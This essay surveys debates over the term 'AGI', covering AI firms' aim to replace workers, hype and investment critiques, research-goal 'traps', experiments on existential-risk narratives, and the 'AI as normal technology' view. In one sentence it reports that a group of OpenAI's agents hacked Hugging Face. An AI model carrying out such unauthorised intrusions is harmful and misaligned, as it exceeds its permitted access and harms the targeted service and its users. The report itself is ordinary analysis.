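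Jacobin's review *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* describes a software engineer whose colleagues now respond to every hard problem with "Why don't you just give it to Claude?" When he does, Claude, Anthropic's model, produces an impressive solution within minutes. He still has his job, but it bothers him that his colleagues no longer treat him as an authority and that he feels replaceable. This is one person's experience, told secondhand, but it is a clear example of a machine beating someone at a task without taking his job.

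A machine can reduce the number of jobs without doing any whole job. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, predicted in 2025 that one person with an AI assistant would do the work of ten, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Warns That AI Will 'Likely' Replace Jobs*. The last part of the work would still need a human, as Lovely says, but the other nine jobs may be gone. If a product takes a tenth of the human time it used to, customers have to buy ten times as much of it to keep everyone employed, and that happens with only some products.

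So the new name, "the Obsoleting Machine," shares a weakness with "AGI" because both refer to something that will arrive later. Someone waiting for a machine that can do every job from end to end could overlook an office losing staff as easily as someone waiting for a new kind of mind.

### Evidence of the aim

Mechanize has stated the goal of replacing human workers more openly than any other company. Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, all formerly of Epoch AI, started it in 2025 to make training material for AI models. Its launch announcement promised data and simulated workplaces that would "enable the full automation of the economy". In these simulations, a model practices office work, which includes using a computer, finishing long tasks that lack clear criteria for success, coordinating with others, and changing priorities after an interruption.

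PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mechanize Aims for ‘Automation of All Work’* reports that Mechanize's founders sized their market by adding up all the wages paid worldwide, roughly $60 trillion a year. Fortune quotes them as putting the American share at about $18 trillion and calling the potential "absurdly large". It also reports that social media users ridiculed Besiroglu for the venture. A few weeks later, he told an audience in San Francisco that the founders wanted a fully automated economy "as fast as possible". Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud* (2025) contrasts this remark with the talk of "augmenting" workers at most AI companies.

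Mechanize is a start-up, and its openness about its goal does not show what OpenAI or Google intends. Its founders also disagree with how some larger companies present the goal. They expect most of AI's value to come from automating ordinary labor rather than from "geniuses in a data center", which echoes a phrase that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses for future AI.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei avoids "AGI" and writes about "powerful AI", which he defines in a way that is closer to Mechanize's definition than the phrase suggests. Powerful AI must be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It must also have every interface available to "a human working virtually", including a mouse, a keyboard and internet access. The first requirement is about intelligence, but the second could describe a remote employee.

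On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed an S-1, the prospectus that a company must publish before selling shares to the American public. Cabot Wealth's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026), an investment newsletter, quotes the central sentence from an amended version. Anthropic estimates that knowledge work was worth more than $40 trillion worldwide in 2025. It describes its near-term opportunity as expanding that value, because AI could make knowledge workers "meaningfully more productive".

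Companies usually measure a potential market by what customers already spend. Hindustan Times' *See How Anthropic Arrived at Its Mind-Boggling $40 Trillion Market Opportunity* explains that the data company Snowflake multiplies its possible customers by what each might pay, and Airbnb counts spending on places to stay. Anthropic, a leading AI company, instead counted the value of the work AI could perform. It appears to agree with Lovely that the industry sees human labor as its market.

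The sentence is still weaker evidence than it looks. The $40 trillion figure measures a market and does not forecast sales. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, less than a tenth of one percent of that figure. Cabot Wealth thinks the figure has to justify Anthropic's spending commitments, nearly $450 billion of which fall due by the end of 2030. But that is about $110 billion a year, or less than 0.3 percent of the value of knowledge work, and Anthropic could in principle earn it by selling tools to people who keep their jobs. The newsletter describes the opportunity as increasing the productivity of knowledge workers "(or replacing them)", but the words in parentheses are its own, not Anthropic's.

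OpenAI has published no matching document. It filed confidentially for a share sale in June 2026, so the public cannot read its prospectus, and by the end of September Altman had signaled that the company would not go ahead, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

Prices are another clue that AI companies aim to replace workers. The Information reported in March 2025 that OpenAI was considering agents at $2,000 a month for well-paid knowledge workers, $10,000 a month for software development and $20,000 a month for doctoral-level research. The software agent would cost $120,000 a year, close to an American developer's salary and far above the price of ordinary software. But a company might also pay that much for a tool that doubled the output of a developer it kept. The start-up Artisan, which sells automated sales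 agents as AI employees, put up billboards in San Francisco in 2024 that read "Stop Hiring Humans", though it continued to hire people itself.

The writer Cory Doctorow, in a passage that Willison (2025) reproduces, says AI companies promise investors a system that can do workers' jobs. In his account of the pitch, an employer will fire a worker, keep half of the salary and pass the other half to the AI company. A guest in Organizing My Thoughts' *The AI Boom Is a Corporate Project. It Can Be Disrupted* similarly argues that the promise of replacing labor excited investors more than ChatGPT did. Both are critics' accounts of what investors want, and neither quotes an investor. Doctorow, who also thinks AI is a financial bubble, accepts that companies are selling the replacement of workers but doubts that they can deliver it.

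### The Turing Trap and the companies' reply

Companies reply that AI will augment people, making workers more productive without replacing them, and that it will create new kinds of work. The best-known account of the choice between automation and augmentation is *The Turing Trap*, a 2022 essay by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson. In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a machine succeeds by passing for a human. Brynjolfsson argues that an excessive focus on human-like machines produces substitutes for people, so workers lose bargaining power and come to depend on whoever controls the technology. If machines instead let people do things they could not do before, people remain indispensable and can insist on a share of the gains. He thinks researchers, executives and policymakers all have too much incentive to automate.

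If Brynjolfsson is right, the term "AGI" could do worse than mislead the public. Most definitions of AGI use human performance as the benchmark, and engineers who aim for that benchmark will tend to build substitutes for workers.

*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) argues that this is unfair to Turing. He was willing to use chess as a test of machine intelligence until 1949, when critics dismissed it as rule-bound and insisted on the mastery of human language. The imitation game was a concession to them. It let Turing replace the question of whether machines can think with a question about what they can do. Lovely makes the same substitution, and opens his chapter on AI with Turing's remark that the original question is too meaningless to discuss.

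Gonçalves also attacks the distinction between automation and augmentation, which he finds vague, poorly tested and hard to square with economic history. The operator of a nineteenth-century knitting frame could turn out far more than any craftsman working by hand. The frame arguably augmented the operator, but it also deprived several other workers of their livelihoods. Brynjolfsson's model case of augmentation is Amazon, because Jeff Bezos reinvented the bookstore instead of automating it. Gonçalves asks how much bargaining power Amazon's subcontracted workers have, and whether the machines in its warehouses augment the workers or the workers augment the machines. Doctorow calls a person who has to serve a machine's needs a "reverse centaur", in contrast to a "centaur", whose abilities a machine amplifies, according to ICWA's *Who serves whom?* (2026).

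Anthropic's figures on how people use Claude show how hard it is to separate automation from augmentation. In February 2025 the company matched about a million conversations to tasks on the US Labor Department's list of occupations. It classed 57 percent of the tasks as augmentation and 43 percent as automation, according to the Japanese technology site @IT's *AI使用率はシャンプー職人や産科医など低／高賃金の仕事で非常に低い* (2025). Automation meant that Claude did the task directly, such as formatting a document, while augmentation meant that Claude and the user worked together, for example by checking a draft or trading ideas.

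That September, Anthropic reported that most businesses using Claude were automating tasks. The earlier sample covered people with free and individual paid accounts, so the two results do not show a trend. Neither result shows whether anyone lost a job. A person who has Claude do the formatting, which Anthropic would count as automation, may have more time for better work. A manager who spends all day discussing ideas with Claude, which Anthropic would count as augmentation, may stop hiring assistants.

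Gonçalves has a good case that "augmenting" does not describe a property of a machine. But one can still ask whether demand for a particular group's labor rose or fell after the machine arrived, and Brynjolfsson's worry about bargaining power requires only that. Looking at demand also makes the companies' reply less reassuring, because a product can augment everyone who uses it and still leave fewer people with jobs.

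Lovely dismisses the reply as "bromides". He points out that the companies' stated goal is to build systems that people will have little hope of competing with. Farm workers could move to jobs that tractors could not do, but an AI with enough general capability could also do many of the new jobs, often more cheaply. The promise of new work is therefore much more convincing for the products that companies sell today than for the goal in OpenAI's Charter. Lovely makes exceptions for work where people want a human or the law requires one, but he does not estimate how many jobs that would leave.

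Gonçalves thinks the argument over imitation distracts from who owns the machines. In his view, "the Turing trap" itself obscures the possibility of democratic control over technology, and he asks why people contest the automation of office work when they have often accepted the automation of manual work. Lovely would agree that ownership matters, since he calls the Obsoleting Project an "inequality engine" that benefits its developers, capital owners and bosses, but he concludes that companies should stop building the machine.

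### Whether anything is hidden

The charge fails if "hide" means keeping a secret. The OpenAI Charter refers openly to economically valuable work. *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI* (Das, 2025) quotes a blog post in which the company concedes that the economic transition "may be very difficult in some ways" and that the basic social and economic contract may have to change. Zuckerberg publicly described rival companies' plans as the automation of all valuable work. Lovely does not allege a secret either. The reviewer in Jacobin notes that he readily calls the companies candid about wanting to do away with human labor, and the broadcaster Krystal Ball, in praise printed on the website for *Obsolete*, writes that they have "been telling everyone who will listen". The physicist Max Tegmark makes a stronger accusation in an endorsement that appears in Lovely's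 *My Book Obsolete is Available Now!*, referring to the "propaganda" used to justify the project.

Anthropic has been blunter about job losses in public than in its pitch to investors, the opposite of what one would expect from a cover-up, though companies might still tell the two groups different things. Amodei told the public in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years and push unemployment to 20 percent. A month later Anthropic started a program to study the effects, with up to 50 research grants of as much as $50,000 each (Albergotti, 2025, *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI’s economic impact*). In September 2025 Amodei said he had felt "a need to warn the world". The passage in the 2026 prospectus about the $40 trillion opportunity is gentler and mentions only making workers more productive. Elsewhere in the prospectus, Anthropic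 warns of economic disruption "greater in magnitude" than that from earlier technologies (Hindustan Times, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*) and commits $200 million to studying it with governments.

A more plausible criticism is that the words make a public aim sound distant and abstract. "AGI" sounds like an event, so people tend to ask when it will happen. When OpenAI describes AGI as "generally smarter than humans" and leaves out the Charter's reference to work, listeners have less reason to connect it with their jobs. The White House went further, objecting that "artificial intelligence" wrongly implies automation.

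Still, this shows only that the words could have that effect. Amodei talks about superhuman machines and lost jobs in the same speeches, and his forecasts got plenty of attention. *Obsolete is a Financial Times Best Economics Book of 2026!* (Lovely, 2026) quotes a Financial Times reviewer who understood Lovely to be arguing that "artificial general intelligence" means the attempt to make people obsolete. The reviewer needed a book to make that connection, which gives Lovely some support, but the connection was not hard to make. To show that the word itself diverts attention, somebody would have to give similar groups of people the same news story, using "AGI" for one group and a phrase such as "machines that replace workers" for the other, and compare what they thought about afterwards.

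The name "machines that replace workers" would leave things out too. It would give people little reason to think about a system that designed new medicines or broke into computer networks, since such a system might displace hardly anyone. Lovely writes that the implications of the race "go far beyond just jobs", and much of his book is about whether people could keep control of the machines.

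## The view that the words serve the companies that use them

Lovely worries that workers will not notice what AI companies plan for them. Other critics focus more on what the companies gain, arguing that talk of AGI attracts investment, makes today's costs look worthwhile and persuades governments to help or not interfere. Such talk could have these effects even if nobody ever built AGI.

### A promise instead of a business plan

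In spring 2019 an interviewer asked Altman how OpenAI would make money. He said the company had no idea, but had made investors a "soft promise" that once it built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system to find a way to pay them back. The audience laughed, and Altman said he really believed it.

The journalist Brian Merchant makes this argument in *AI Generated Business* (2024), a report for the AI Now Institute, a US research group critical of large technology companies. In his account, OpenAI came out of a decade of very low interest rates, when investors would fund an ambitious story and wait for revenue. Its mission to build safe AGI for everyone helped it compete with Google for researchers and press attention. After ChatGPT's success, OpenAI needed far more money for computing, and the same story helped sell software to businesses. A manager who wants to cut labor costs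 has a reason to buy from the company that says it is closest to building a machine that can do anyone's job.

Merchant also thinks OpenAI brought up AGI when it needed something. The Charter, which made AGI the company's central goal, came out two months after OpenAI announced Elon Musk's departure and new donors. The headline announcing Microsoft's 2019 investment included "AGI". In May 2024, after the actress Scarlett Johansson accused OpenAI of imitating her voice, the company announced that it was training a new model on its "path to AGI". Two months later, with investors asking when AI would pay off, it introduced a five-level scale whose top level was AI that could do the work of a whole organization.

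The pattern is suggestive, but Merchant's timeline includes a large exception. OpenAI's statement announcing its $10 billion deal with Microsoft in January 2023 did not mention AGI. The company was also raising money or handling controversy for much of this period, so many mentions of AGI would have fallen near such an event by chance. A proper test would count every mention and compare months with these events to months without them, which Merchant does not do.

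He adds that "artificial intelligence" was itself a sales pitch. McCarthy said in a 1973 debate that he invented the term while trying to get money for the Dartmouth study. But the field he named turned out to be real, so a term coined to raise money can still describe something.

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) tries to explain why excitement about AGI has lasted so long. In ordinary hype, expectations for a new product rise, investors rush in before the opportunity closes, and disappointment follows. "Deep hype" is about a promise so sweeping and distant that nobody can check it yet. The vagueness helps the hype last, because one investor can imagine cures for disease while another imagines cheap labor. A narrow technology such as insulin recovers from failure much less easily, because everyone knows what it was supposed to do.

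Belsunces Gonçalves calls the next part of the mechanism a "sociotechnical fiction", an imagined machine that blog posts, scenarios and technical documents present as if it nearly existed. People take it seriously because it comes from scientists and engineers. Venture capitalists, who make risky bets on young companies in the hope of a few enormous returns, need such stories. Their money pays for real products like ChatGPT, which make the story more believable and attract more money. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion, then the largest funding round for a private technology start-up.

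Belsunces Gonçalves lists nine kinds of uncertainty that keep the cycle going. Four concern what AGI is, what it is for, when it will arrive and what it will be worth. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between countries, human survival and ethics. Timing is the clearest example. In September 2024 Altman put superintelligence "a few thousand days" away, which is close enough to justify investing now but too vague for anyone to hold him to it. Four months later he said OpenAI knew how to build AGI.

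This paper is theoretical and relies on public statements by industry leaders, with no interviews with investors or data on why they invested. If, as it argues, nobody can check the promises, then critics can't show that they are empty either. The predicted dates for some of the promises have also arrived. In January 2025 Altman predicted that AI agents would soon join the workforce, and they have. Amodei said in 2024 that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, and whether it has depends on how strictly one reads his definition.

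### Excusing costs and winning political favor

In a 2025 chapter, the AI Now Institute calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". If a future machine might solve any problem, almost any present harm or expense looks small by comparison. The institute's main example is Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who dismissed concerns about the emissions from AI data centers. He argued that people are not organized to solve climate change, so it is better to build the data centers and bet on AI to solve it. The institute notes that people selling earlier technical fixes at least had to show how the fixes would work.

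Schmidt's argument is a bet that could be sensible, depending on how much the data centers emit, how likely AI is to find something useful, and how much of the remaining work is political. For example, an AI could design a better battery, but governments would still have to approve the power lines.

The chapter describes two more ways in which companies benefit. Talk of a race to AGI makes AGI seem inevitable, because if one company doesn't build it another will, and this gives governments an excuse to do little about the AI that people already use. The expectation of AGI also keeps money going into data and computing power, which a handful of companies control. The institute compares this with the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, in which the US government spent $1 billion on advanced AI, partly out of fear of Japan, and failed to reach its goals.

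In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), sociologist Alex Hanna and linguist Emily Bender call claims about AGI a cover for abandoning the social contract. They think the idea makes a program that predicts words look fit to do science or fill gaps in social services, so politicians can offer people software instead of the funding they need. Altman has proposed "universal basic compute", which would give everyone a share of a powerful AI's capacity, much as a basic income would give everyone money. Hanna and Bender doubt that temporary use of a big computer would meet anyone's needs.

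They also say that promises of AGI helped motivate two political decisions. One was Stargate, a $500 billion data-center project that Trump announced at the White House in January 2025. There is good evidence that its backers talked about AGI, since Son stood beside the president and told reporters that AGI was coming "very, very soon". The other was a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the House of Representatives passed in May 2025. Hanna and Bender do not identify a lawmaker who voted for it because of AGI, and companies have reason to oppose fifty sets of state rules whether or not they expect AGI. The Senate removed the ban from the bill that July by 99 votes to 1, so any promises of AGI were not enough to make it law.

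### Six traps for researchers

AGI is a goal for researchers as well as companies. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* addresses the research community, and two of its sixteen authors work at Google. It describes six "traps", or obstacles to choosing good research goals, and argues that talk of AGI makes each of them worse.

| Trap | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
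| Illusion of consensus | People share a word and assume they share a goal | OpenAI's Charter defined AGI by work, but its agreement with Microsoft reportedly used a profit test |
| Supercharging bad science | Vague concepts lead to claims that no experiment could refute | Researchers described a model's ability to link objects with a wider visual context as "imagination" |
| Presuming value-neutrality | Researchers present a choice about values as a technical matter | Proposals to define "universal intelligence" leave out the question of which abilities a society should want |
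| Goal lottery | Money, luck or fashion selects the goal | Researchers compete for top benchmark scores, which bring prestige but poorly predict performance in real use |
| Generality debt | Developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off hard decisions | Engineers struggle to test a "universal algorithm" under standard operating conditions, because nobody has said what those are |
| Normalized exclusion | People with relevant knowledge have no say in the goals | Recognition software mistook Black people for gorillas in 2015, and the problem persisted more than eight years later |

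The paper's reasons are plausible, but it does not measure how much talk of AGI contributes to each problem. Researchers would probably still chase benchmark scores if everyone dropped the term, and the photo-labeling failure had little to do with AGI. The paper recommends more specific and more varied goals, and a larger role for other disciplines and for the people whom AI affects.

They also consider the objection that researchers could keep AGI as a goal and define it better, as Morris and colleagues tried to do. They admit they can't rule this out, but they think AGI appeals to people as a single goal for the whole field, which conflicts with having many goals. They doubt that a careful definition could remove the popular associations of "intelligence" and "generality", which let interested parties project utopias or disasters onto the term.

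Their best historical example is deep learning, which the field neglected for decades while industry invested heavily in expert systems, programs that follow hand-written rules. This history is a good argument for letting researchers pursue several approaches at once, and a reason to be careful with surveys of what most researchers believe.

One such survey comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. It had 475 respondents and accompanied a study that 24 experienced researchers conducted from summer 2024 to spring 2025, according to The Decoder. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, and 19 percent worked for companies. According to van der Weij, an AI safety researcher who summarized the results, 77 percent put designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of directly pursuing AGI, and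 the other 23 percent preferred direct pursuit.

This result is weaker than it sounds because the two options are compatible. Someone at OpenAI who works on AGI could sincerely choose the first. A more informative question would have been whether researchers should pursue AGI if the risks were acceptable.

The same survey found that 76 percent of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The AI Now Institute cites this as evidence against the companies' promises. But the respondents answered more than a year before the leading models of 2026 came out, and the companies have never had to rely on scale alone.

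Respondents were more critical of hype. In the chapter on *AI Perception vs. Reality*, led by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, 79 percent disagreed that the current perception of AI matched the reality, and 74 percent said hype was driving the direction of research. Only 36 percent of those surveyed, about 170 people, chose to answer these questions, and people annoyed by hype were probably more likely to do so.

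### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

In 2023 a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, lists other critics who thought the subject was getting too much attention. Belsunces Gonçalves similarly claims that the idea of AGI displaces concern about biased algorithms, environmental damage and lost jobs.

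*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the argument that talk of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster) distracts from current harms into two steps. Such talk must first change what people do, for example by leading politicians to write laws about future AI, and that change must then take attention away from current harms. The paper finds little support for either step, and points out that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems in 2024. One state's record is weak evidence, though, because nobody knows what California would have done if the public had never heard that AI might cause human extinction.

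An experiment can supply the missing comparison. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

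In each experiment, some participants read five news headlines with short introductions that presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone similar across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

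The table shows the effect of reading the existential-risk headlines, in points on the rating scale. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing 69 hypotheses, which they had registered in advance.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | Not measured | +0.25* |
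| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | Not measured | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, the numbers in the lower three rows should be negative, but only one is. In Study 2, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms almost half a point lower, a result that just missed significance after the correction. Study 3, which was larger and had each participant rate every statement instead of one per category, did not reproduce the drop. Participants in every group of Study 3 also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

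The experiment is good evidence against the idea that alarming headlines make people forget about deepfakes. It is weaker evidence about attention over time, because participants read five headlines once and answered immediately. They could also rate both dangers highly, while a newspaper editor with one free slot on the front page has to choose. And the experiment varied stories about risk, not the words "AGI" and "superintelligence", so it cannot show whether a different name would have changed anyone's priorities. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

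*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of worry more directly by testing messages about AI on 1,063 people. Concern rose more when a message dealt with immediate harms, such as lost jobs or damage to relationships and mental health, than when it dealt with extinction. Some of the researchers work for advocacy groups and wanted to learn how to mobilize the public, so they had a stake in the question but little reason to favor jobs as the answer. If the companies talk about superintelligence to stop people from worrying about jobs, they don't seem to be succeeding.

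Polls also cast doubt on the idea that talk of superhuman AI wins political favor. The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), 64 percent wanted efforts to develop superhuman AI either suspended until someone proves it safe or banned outright. In AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), voters preferred mandatory government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by nearly three to one. Both organizations campaign for stricter rules, and the 64 percent figure does not show whether people were thinking of extinction, jobs or something else. Still, a company hoping to avoid regulation would not want the public to support such restrictions.

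None of these studies sampled lawmakers, investors or research funders, the groups critics mostly have in mind. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about Hoes and Gilardi, whose results do not show what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. These groups face different constraints from survey participants. A funder with a fixed budget cannot spend the same money on both superintelligence research and studies of biased hiring software. An investor may read that a technology could overpower humanity and decide to buy shares in a company building it.

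Researchers could study this by comparing grants, committee hearings and the subjects of bills before and after a burst of AGI talk. So far the evidence is mostly single events. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) describes a forum on AGI and national security that the group held with the Future of Life Institute in the US Capitol in September 2025. The forum shows that AGI can get lawmakers' time, but not what they would have discussed otherwise.

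### Critics who take superintelligence literally

Many opponents of the AI companies believe that superintelligence is possible and dangerous. Hinton signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a ban, and Lovely and the sponsors of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act are also critics of the industry. The AI Now Institute argues that such people still help the companies, because describing AI as all-powerful advertises it and encourages the belief that the United States must beat China to it. Merchant similarly says it is "immaterial" whether OpenAI's founders believed in the dangers, since an executive may find a product more attractive because it is dangerous.

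The ethics chapter of the AAAI (2025) report, led by the computer scientists Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell, questions whether companies gain from a story in which their technology ends humanity. That doubt has more force now than when they wrote it. Whether fear helps a company depends a good deal on whether it influences investors or legislators. A frightening reputation may have helped OpenAI raise money in 2023, but by September 2026 it had also helped produce the bill to ban superintelligence.

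Some versions of the critique also depended on AI not working very well. Rehak (2025) wrote in *AI Narrative Breakdown* that all existing AI systems, including large language models, were "undoubtedly" domain-specific, and that none was general-purpose in any meaningful way. The AI Now Institute said that the mythology of AGI masked "the shallowness of today's AI models". Hanna and Bender described chatbots as proficient at one thing, predicting words. In 2024 Merchant called the business case for AI "deeply dubious", noting that OpenAI had annualized revenue of $3.4 billion when one investor had estimated that the industry needed $600 billion.

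Critics can no longer say that AGI talk is a cover for products that barely work. The models of 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and a group of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. In the first nine months of the year, Anthropic alone took in almost ten times Merchant's figure for OpenAI. It is still unclear whether the industry will earn back what it is spending.

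The argument about incentives does not depend on the products being bad. In April 2026 Anthropic announced its Mythos model but withheld it from the public, saying it was too dangerous. Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, called this "a strategic announcement" and objected that the restriction kept independent experts from checking the company's claims. A company can time an announcement to suit itself and still be telling the truth, so her first remark is little evidence against Anthropic's claims about Mythos. Her objection to the restriction becomes more important as models improve, because outsiders need to know what a powerful system can do without relying only on the company selling it.

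The objection to excusing present harms also still applies, though more narrowly. An AI that can do real science makes Schmidt's bet on climate change more reasonable than it was in 2025, but the data centers still produce emissions, and somebody should still have to show that the bet is worth it.

The complaint about exclusion has become stronger as AI has improved. The AI Now Institute wants nurses to have a say in how hospitals use AI, and objects that stories about AGI treat workers as if they could not shape the future. When the software was poor, nurses could often wait for the hospital to give up on it. A system that does much of their job well enough will probably stay, on terms the hospital and the vendor agreed to before consulting the nurses.

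## The view that AGI is not a milestone

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, then computer scientists at Princeton, argued in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, in May 2025 that AGI is not a milestone. Unlike the many critics who doubt that AI companies can build AGI at all, they thought a company might well build something that met a respectable definition. But they didn't think this would give businesses, regulators or safety researchers any reason to change their plans.

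### Capability and impact

People often compare the race to AGI with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The bomb was a good milestone because nobody could doubt the explosion, and because it quickly changed the war and then world politics. Kapoor and Narayanan think AGI would have neither property.

Kapoor and Narayanan cited the reception of o3 as evidence that people would not recognize AGI. OpenAI had just released the model, which could search the web and use other software while it reasoned. The economist Tyler Cowen was ready to call it AGI, while other people saw a marginal improvement. Kapoor and Narayanan then imagined a far better version that could find any page online and run any code it needed. It would play superhuman chess, for instance, by downloading a chess engine. This version would plausibly meet some definitions of AGI, but they expected it to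 fail badly at many real-world tasks, and it could not learn a new skill from experience without retraining.

The central argument for this view is that an AI system's impact depends on the world around it as well as on its capabilities. If a model can draft contracts, its effect on lawyers also depends on whether somebody builds a usable product, whether lawyers learn to check its work, what the courts allow and how firms reorganize.

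OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, which combines capability and impact. Kapoor and Narayanan find this definition appealing because such a machine would obviously matter, but they call it a category error to test for that in a laboratory. An AI cannot outperform a medical researcher without permission to run large experiments on people, and they think society should refuse that permission however capable the AI is. Morris and colleagues prefer to judge a system by what it could do, which avoids this error, but Kapoor and Narayanan argue that this is little help in predicting what will happen. A company can also train its models for whatever benchmark defines AGI without making them more useful.

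They had described the route from capability to impact a month earlier, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. "Normal" was their word for any technology that people can control and that spreads through society in familiar ways, and they counted electricity and the internet as normal. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 presentation for the World Bank, divided the route into four stages:

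| Stage | Example | What slows it down | How to measure progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Large language models | Researchers crowding into the same ideas | Benchmarks |
| Innovation in products | AI code editors | Making a capable model reliable | Experiments on whether a product helps its users |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Learning curves and safety concerns | Surveys |
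| Adaptation | Extreme personalization | Reorganizing firms, changing laws and norms | Economic indicators |

Claims to have built AGI usually rest on evidence from the top row. Kapoor and Narayanan expect the lower rows to take decades, during which people will move to tasks machines have not yet taken over.

They make a similar argument about safety. They define capability as the ability to solve specified tasks correctly, and power as the ability to change the environment. Amodei's description of "powerful AI" mixes the two. Proving an unsolved theorem takes capability, but a machine can order materials or direct experiments only if somebody connects it to suppliers and laboratories. They conclude that no level of capability automatically causes people to lose control.

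### Electricity and other precedents

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through firms and society after its invention. The best-known example of slow diffusion is the electric dynamo. IDEO's *Management Strategies for Normal Technologies* recounts that for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first generating station, dynamos were widespread but their effect did not appear in productivity statistics. The example goes back to the economic historian Paul David, who asked in 1990 whether such delays are normal for general-purpose technologies, according to Buteau's *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*.

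*AI's three stage revolution* explains why factories took so long to benefit fully from electricity. Steam-powered factories ran their machines from rotating shafts and belts, so the machines had to stand where the shafts could reach them. Early electric factories kept this arrangement. Engineers and managers later gave each machine its own motor, powered by wire, which let them lay out the factory according to the flow of materials. Much of the gain came from the new layout, so a better motor in an old factory could deliver only part of it.

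Kapoor and Narayanan add that annual growth during the Industrial Revolution averaged below 3 percent and was remarkable for how many decades it lasted. In their view, the internet barely affected economic growth. Narayanan notes that over a few decades it nonetheless came to mediate most knowledge work, eliminated some professions and changed many others. A technology can therefore transform how people work without anyone being able to say which year it happened.

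Early figures on AI seemed to follow this pattern. Narayanan estimated in his presentation that about 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours. The resulting gain in labor productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI saved about a quarter of the time in the hours when people used it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, also reported that fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used its "thinking" models on a given day, almost a year after their release, so the availability of a model is a poor guide to how much people use it. These figures predate the agents of 2026 and cannot show how quickly firms are adopting those agents.

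The historical argument is also limited because there have been only a few general-purpose technologies, and people disagree about which one AI resembles. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) concludes that disputes over whether AGI will transform society are mostly philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technological change, not about the machines. If so, no benchmark score could settle them. But we can still ask why each earlier technology was slow and whether the same obstacle applies to AI. For example, few offices have to be remodeled before people can use a chatbot in them.

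### The 2026 restatement

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) restated the position and announced a nonprofit research organization, STABL. Rishi Bommasani, an AI researcher, had joined the original authors, Kapoor and Narayanan. The three call advanced AI a transformative general-purpose technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still expect human and organizational change to set the pace of its effects.

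Kapoor and colleagues chart views of AI on two axes, one for taking AI's potential seriously and one for taking the bottlenecks seriously. Many AI executives score high on potential and low on bottlenecks, because they expect superintelligence to overcome them. Some of the industry's harshest critics, who concentrate on slowing AI's capabilities, also score this way. People who score low on potential and high on bottlenecks treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want technology to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues take both potential and bottlenecks seriously, and think too few others do.

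Suppose, for example, that a drug takes four years to discover and another eight to test and approve. An AI that made discovery instantaneous would cut the total by a third, and getting even better at discovery would save no more time. The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any process with a slow step. Kapoor and colleagues go further than skeptics often do and ask whether regulators could safely speed up the trials, perhaps by doing more testing in computer simulations.

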